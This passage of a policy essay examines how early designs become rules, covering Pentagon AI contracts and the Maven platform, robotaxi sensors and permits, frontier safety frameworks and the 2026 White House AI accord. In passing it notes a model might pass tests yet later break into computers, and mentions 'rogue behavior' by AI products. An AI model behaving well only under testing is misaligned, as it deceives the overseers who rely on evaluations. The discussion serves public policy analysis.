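OpenAI's agreement permits any lawful use but subjects surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Tillipman thinks the main difference from Anthropic's terms is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted the contract itself to prohibit two uses, whereas OpenAI's contract refers to rules that the Pentagon interprets, so the Pentagon normally decides first whether a use is allowed.

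OpenAI added stronger language within days, after a public backlash that included a user boycott. Under the new text, nobody may "intentionally" use the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could undo the prohibition. If an analyst asked for everyone who had phoned a foreign suspect, and the results included 300 Americans, the Pentagon could reply that it never intended to watch Americans. A flat ban on mass surveillance would make this defense harder, though lawyers could still argue about whether 300 people count as "mass".

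Even a clearly worded limit may not stop a forbidden use. The supplier has to learn of the use, which is difficult on a classified network. Under ordinary federal contracts, it must usually keep working during a dispute, and the remedy is typically money. Tillipman notes that many military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules and have only the dispute procedures that the two sides negotiate. The supplier might be able to end the contract, but only after the use it objected to has happened.

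If a classifier recognizes a request as domestic surveillance, it can block the request before any violation occurs, and nobody has to win a dispute months later. OpenAI's control over its own cloud deployment and classifiers may therefore protect people better than its contract language does. Oddly, the Pentagon expelled a company whose two bans it could have broken without any technical obstacle, and hired one that says it can check for itself whether customers cross its red lines.

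The control may be weaker than it looks. Amodei, a competitor, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's memo suggests that the "any lawful use" provision would prevail if the classifiers blocked something it allows. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the government would work with the company for its models "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

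Less is public about the terms that xAI and Google accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His memo covers every contract for AI services, so xAI and Google have presumably agreed to "any lawful use" as well.

Michael now says relying on a single model was a mistake, whoever made it, because a supplier can fall behind its rivals. Using several models reduces that risk and protects the military if one company withdraws. It also gives some protection against one model's errors, though different models often make the same ones. But it adds no protection against harmful but legal uses, because every supplier has accepted roughly the same terms.

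That design depends heavily on the Pentagon's own lawyers, testers and commanders. Bot Mutiny reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a Pentagon council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, only three of its ten authorized responsible-AI jobs were filled.

### The same terms for civilian agencies

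GSA has proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases. Under its draft clause, an AI system could not refuse to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". This could affect safeguards unrelated to war. For example, the triage company trained its model not to recommend sedative doses. A federal hospital that bought the system might argue that this refusal was only company policy and that the law allowed the question.

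GSA has since revised the draft, but Will reported that suppliers still objected to parts of the new version, which was still a proposal at that point. If GSA adopts a strict version, suppliers will have to decide whether to loosen the safeguards on their ordinary products or build separate products for the government. Claude Gov shows that a company can build a separate government product without changing the safeguards for its other customers.

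### The platform stayed

While the Pentagon was removing the model from Maven, it was committing further to the platform. It has made Maven a program of record, which means it has its own place in the defense budget and a plan for long-term support. It has also replaced several other systems with Maven and awarded Palantir up to $244 million of work without competition, which is more than the ceiling of Anthropic's whole agreement.

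Many of the safeguards that determine how military AI fails would normally be in the platform. When an analyst asks for possible targets in a district, for example, the platform checks whether she may see the data and selects the images and reports the model will use to propose targets. It also controls whether an officer sees the evidence behind each proposal, whether a second person must agree, and what is logged. An officer who must review 50 proposals an hour has an average of 72 seconds for each, regardless of which company's model wrote them.

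| Layer | Safeguards it can hold | What the Pentagon did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training to refuse some requests; filters | Replaced Claude with several rivals |
| Supplier's contract | Bans on particular uses | Required "any lawful use" instead |
| Platform | Access to data, approval steps, logs | Kept Maven and expanded it |
| Military rules and staff | Testing, legal review, weapons policy | Relied on them more heavily |

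Little is public about how Maven handles these steps, so outsiders can't judge whether its design is better or worse than an alternative. Tillipman adds that when a model reaches the military through a company like Palantir, the terms may be spread over several contracts, so the AI company's own agreement with the Pentagon may not determine how soldiers use its model.

Nobody has tried to remove Maven, so the evidence that it is locked in is weaker than the evidence that Claude was not. The program has survived the loss of a major supplier. Google worked on an early version and decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The Pentagon could order Palantir out too, but this would be much harder because a new platform would need connections to the same intelligence sources and its own accreditation, and thousands of users would have to learn it. Rivals were ready to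 replace Claude, whereas the Pentagon has reduced its alternatives to Maven by retiring the systems that Maven replaced.

### The power of a single buyer

The removal worked partly because one organization could order it. In the coordination experiments, players stayed with a worse choice because nobody wanted to move first. Military offices could not wait for others to move first, since they all had the same deadline. By contrast, if 80 independent hospitals had five-year triage contracts that expired at different times, only about nine would reach the end of a contract in seven months, and some of those would renew.

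A single buyer also changes what suppliers compete on. A company that insists on nurse approval loses only the hospitals that dislike it, but a company that insists on a limit the Pentagon rejects loses the entire American military market. Its rivals then have a reason to offer fewer limits, as Altman expected xAI to do.

The Pentagon's power extends beyond its own networks. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Judge Lin struck down the measure that would have gone furthest, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. That order would have made the Pentagon's view of acceptable limits a condition of trade between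 private companies.

Other customers pushed in the opposite direction. The boycott that led OpenAI to strengthen its surveillance terms also helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. A company that sells to hundreds of millions of people can refuse the military more easily than one that sells only weapons software, and it has more to lose if the public dislikes its military contracts.

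Being first on military networks gave Anthropic loyal users and a clearance that had taken 18 months to get, but it did not force later suppliers to match the two bans. Instead, the Pentagon now requires new AI companies to leave such bans out of their contracts. Hegseth created that rule with a memo, and a later secretary could withdraw it just as quickly. But a secretary who wanted different safeguards in Maven would have to negotiate with Palantir or start building a replacement.

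## Robotaxis and general-purpose models: whether early designs are becoming the rules

The Pentagon could dictate terms because it was the only buyer on its networks. No single buyer has that power over robotaxis or the AI models the public uses. Regulators, standards bodies and companies there are still deciding which safeguards later entrants will have to copy.

### Lasers, cameras and remote staff

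Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, and China's Baidu were among the first to carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Their cars use cameras to detect signs and traffic lights, radar to measure speed, and lidar to measure distance by timing laser pulses. If the software can't determine what to do, the car can get advice from a remote employee or stop.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Texas in 2025 with cars that rely on cameras and software that estimates distances from the images. According to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026), the service in some US cities now includes the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

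Suppose cameras and lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But heavy rain affects both, and if their misses had a correlation of 0.1, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000. Adding lidar to cameras would then prevent about 90% of the misses. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software has to resolve conflicts between them. He is partly right, since a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake unnecessarily more often.

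Baidu gained early government backing in November 2017, when China's Ministry of Science and Technology named it the national platform for automated driving. Other companies could still compete, and in 2022 Beijing issued permits for cars with an empty driver's seat to Baidu and its rival Pony.ai on the same day. The carmaker XPeng has since announced a robotaxi without lidar.

Waymo's advantage was an early permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a weaker kind of favor because any company that qualifies can get one. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its deployment permit on the same day as Waymo in 2021. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

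Most robotaxi companies use lidar, so it is close to a de facto standard. Later companies may have followed Waymo, or their engineers may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

### What regulators want to see

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a car is safe on city streets at up to 45 miles per hour. Narrower claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, would support it, and each would need test results. A company with lidar can cite measured distances. The standard also allows a company with only cameras to make the same claim, but the company has to find other evidence for it.

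| Rule | Main requirements | Does it prescribe the first operators' sensors? |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Safety case | No |
| California's driverless permits | Communication link to remote staff, data recorder, plan for dealing with police and firefighters | No |
| UN Regulation 157 (2020) | Detection at least 46 meters ahead; a driver ready to take over | No |
| New UN regulation on automated driving | Safety case, safety management system, monitoring in use | No |
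| AV STEP (US federal proposal, 2025) | Independent assessment of the safety case, for companies that volunteer | No |

A bill before Congress in 2026 would require safety cases nationwide. California's DMV has also proposed adding a safety case to its permit applications.

California's requirement for a communication link comes closest to prescribing an early operator's design, because it is written for fleets monitored by remote staff. But California wrote the requirement before it issued its first driverless permit, so the state was not copying a licensed product.

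American car law did build in one design, the car with a human driver. Federal safety standards specified controls such as a brake pedal, much as the nuclear licensing rules assumed cooling water. A manufacturer could ask for an exemption, but the law has long capped these at 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025, federal regulators announced that they would rewrite several of the standards for cars without manual controls.

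Even a rule that doesn't specify equipment can favor the first companies to deploy if officials want a lot of evidence. In the United States, about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars beat that rate, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. A newcomer with 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 50 years to drive that far. None of the rules in the table requires this, and a good safety case can also use simulations and closed-course tests. But an official who has seen Waymo's mileage may find a newcomer's simulations unconvincing.

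### Fewer crashes, then a freeway ban

The best crash data are Waymo's. Kusano and colleagues, many of them Waymo employees, published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to that January. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Such crashes are rare, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 99%. Waymo itself reports a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

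These figures compare Waymo with the average human driver, not with a robotaxi of another design. Tesla's service had covered far fewer miles, and Tesla marked the descriptions in its federal crash reports as confidential for most of the service's first year. So nobody can yet tell from the crash record whether lidar makes a robotaxi safer.

Waymo's figures also come almost entirely from ordinary streets, because it opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), Waymo stopped the rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles. It resumed the rides in late July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding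 back traffic.

According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11 by changing its deployment permit. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, and *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports a further recall. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

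Waymo said that its cars on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A crash comparison would therefore have missed the hazard, even though a road crew might have been standing in the closed lane.

Waymo can update its whole fleet from one place, so it got a correction out within weeks, while the collision warning fault in airliners took more than a decade to correct. But Waymo's correction did not work well enough, and every car had the same weakness. A similar problem appeared in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark. Many Waymo cars sent remote staff requests for confirmation at the same time, and some blocked intersections while they waited.

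By the lock-in test, neither Waymo nor Baidu has fixed the design that others must follow. The DMV can also restrict a permit within a week, which makes it hard for a licensed operator to keep a faulty design on the road.

### A company policy that became law

General-purpose models provide a comparison missing from the histories of state-backed designs, because one important safeguard started without government help. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, based on an idea it had developed with the nonprofit now called METR. The policy named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic would test for these capabilities as its models grew. Higher levels of danger required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

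Such documents are now called frontier safety frameworks. The British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI published a framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, each with its own scale of danger. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published one.

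| Text | If a model is too dangerous for its safeguards | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (September 2023) | Pause training or deployment | Company promise |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Do not develop or deploy it | Public promise by 16 companies |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it until the risk is acceptable | Voluntary way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act |
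| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Do what the company's own framework says | State law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The later texts kept the published document, the danger thresholds and the safeguards tied to them, but not the promise to stop in its original form. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but lets them decide what to promise. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that pausing would do little good if competitors carried on.

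The form of the first design remained in use after its strictest safeguard was dropped, even at the company that invented the design. Similarly, Doctronic's agreement in Utah keeps the supplier in place while reducing human checks.

Lawmakers also added requirements that the companies had not chosen. SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. The EU code requires outside evaluators in many cases and covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months earlier.

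Newcomers have a lot of freedom under these rules. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that meets both conditions must write a framework, but it can use safeguards that Anthropic never considered. Lock-in could come later if officials get used to one set of thresholds and tests and start to treat anything else as incomplete.

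The case also suggests that a design can become a rule without state favor. Officials were looking for something to put in a new law, and Anthropic had a finished document. But one example can't show how often this happens, and Anthropic was already a leading laboratory that governments consulted.

### Six signatures on one page

The White House has chosen a looser arrangement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Musk said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the accord is under 400 words long, with four substantive points and no stated way to hold a company liable.

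The companies promised internal controls against risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and against models hacking other systems in unintended ways. An outside auditor would assess whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

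Future competitors had no part in writing the accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice a year earlier. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed.

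In December the White House added dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

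The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on these dates with the companies. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the commitment as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The wording suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards, some very low. The advantage is that no company's design would bind the others.

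In Burnat and Davidson's model, independent audits make a vendor safer because they raise its chance of being punished. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, its own board reads the report, and nobody has a stated power to punish. This is much weaker than the audit in the model, though an auditor could still find a fault that the company wants to fix, or alarm a director who worries about lawsuits.

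Microsoft, Amazon and later entrants don't have to meet the accord. But the task force may go beyond the accord's four points. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. The accord itself leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into laws or regulations.

### Testing before release

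Voluntary safety promises don't always become law. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) records that seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, promised the Biden administration in 2023 that they would carry out internal and external security testing. The White House (2024) reported that the group had grown to 15 companies in 2023 and that Apple had since joined. It called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order that built on them.

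Government testing of models continued after the change of president. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor have had agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

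An executive order in June 2026 added a second process, in which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". That label means the model has advanced cyber capabilities, not that it is safe. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had canceled a signing event in May, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

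By its own terms, the order creates no licensing system, but Tillipman argues that government purchasing can create one, because agencies can't easily test a frontier model themselves and will rely on a central assessment. A contracting officer might first give extra credit to a supplier whose model has gone through that assessment, then make it a minimum requirement once every serious bidder has done so. Contractors that sell to the government may then demand the same from the AI companies whose models they use, including those with no government contract.

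This has happened before. FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, began as White House guidance to agencies. It soon became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and Congress later wrote it into law. Accessibility rules went further by affecting products sold outside government. Congress required agencies to buy technology that disabled people could use, and suppliers often found it cheaper to build one accessible product for everyone than to maintain two versions.

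Tillipman wrote three months before the accord, but the same thing could happen to it. An agency could ask bidders for proof of an outside audit, and Microsoft and Amazon would then have a reason to get one whether or not they had signed. The government might drop the accord's terms just as easily, as it did with much of the Biden program. FedRAMP had an office and a detailed baseline that agencies could cite in a contract, but the accord is one page long, so companies would first have to turn it into something an official can check.

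Suppliers also contest what the government proposes. Tillipman describes how defense contractors narrowed a Pentagon cybersecurity program and slowed it for years. A large company can afford such a fight, and its lobbyists may win changes that suit its product.

### Who gains from a minimum standard

Safety rules can protect established companies because much of the cost of complying is the same for companies of any size. Suppose a safety team and outside audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, 4% for one at SB 53's threshold of $500 million, and half for one with $40 million.

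Compliance cost is probably not the main obstacle for a company that wants to train a frontier model, since the computing alone can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule's assumptions about the product could matter more. Suppose an agency required every supplier to monitor its model for signs of misuse after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but one that publishes its model for anyone to download could not, even if it had removed dangerous material from the training data and made misuse much harder. The rule would then put open models at a disadvantage, as Part 50 did to reactors that aren't cooled by water.

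The case for a minimum standard is that competition also weakens safeguards. OpenAI's exception for a rival's release and Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause both depend on what competitors might do. A rule that binds everyone removes that excuse. It also covers companies that would never have written a framework on their own, and SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking a promise that previously carried no penalty.

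Mueller and Yoo think voluntary standards from open committees are the best practical option. They argue that several standards can compete, so that companies learn which practices work, and that experts can revise standards faster than a legislature can revise a law. They concede that industry may capture the process, since the people who know the technology best often have different interests from the public. An open committee at least lets rivals and outside experts object, and the accord had no such process before its signing.

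Whether a rule protects the leading companies or raises the minimum safety standard therefore depends on how it describes the safeguard. Requirements to report incidents, protect employees who speak up and honor published promises leave newcomers free to build something different. Requiring a particular monitoring method or a secret benchmark takes away that freedom, and a company that fails a secret benchmark may never learn what it should have done.

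Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method for testing models, approve independent assessors and keep only the details of real threats classified. This would be closer to Part 68, which let any manufacturer connect a telephone that passed published tests. But a model that behaves well in a test may still break into someone's computer later.
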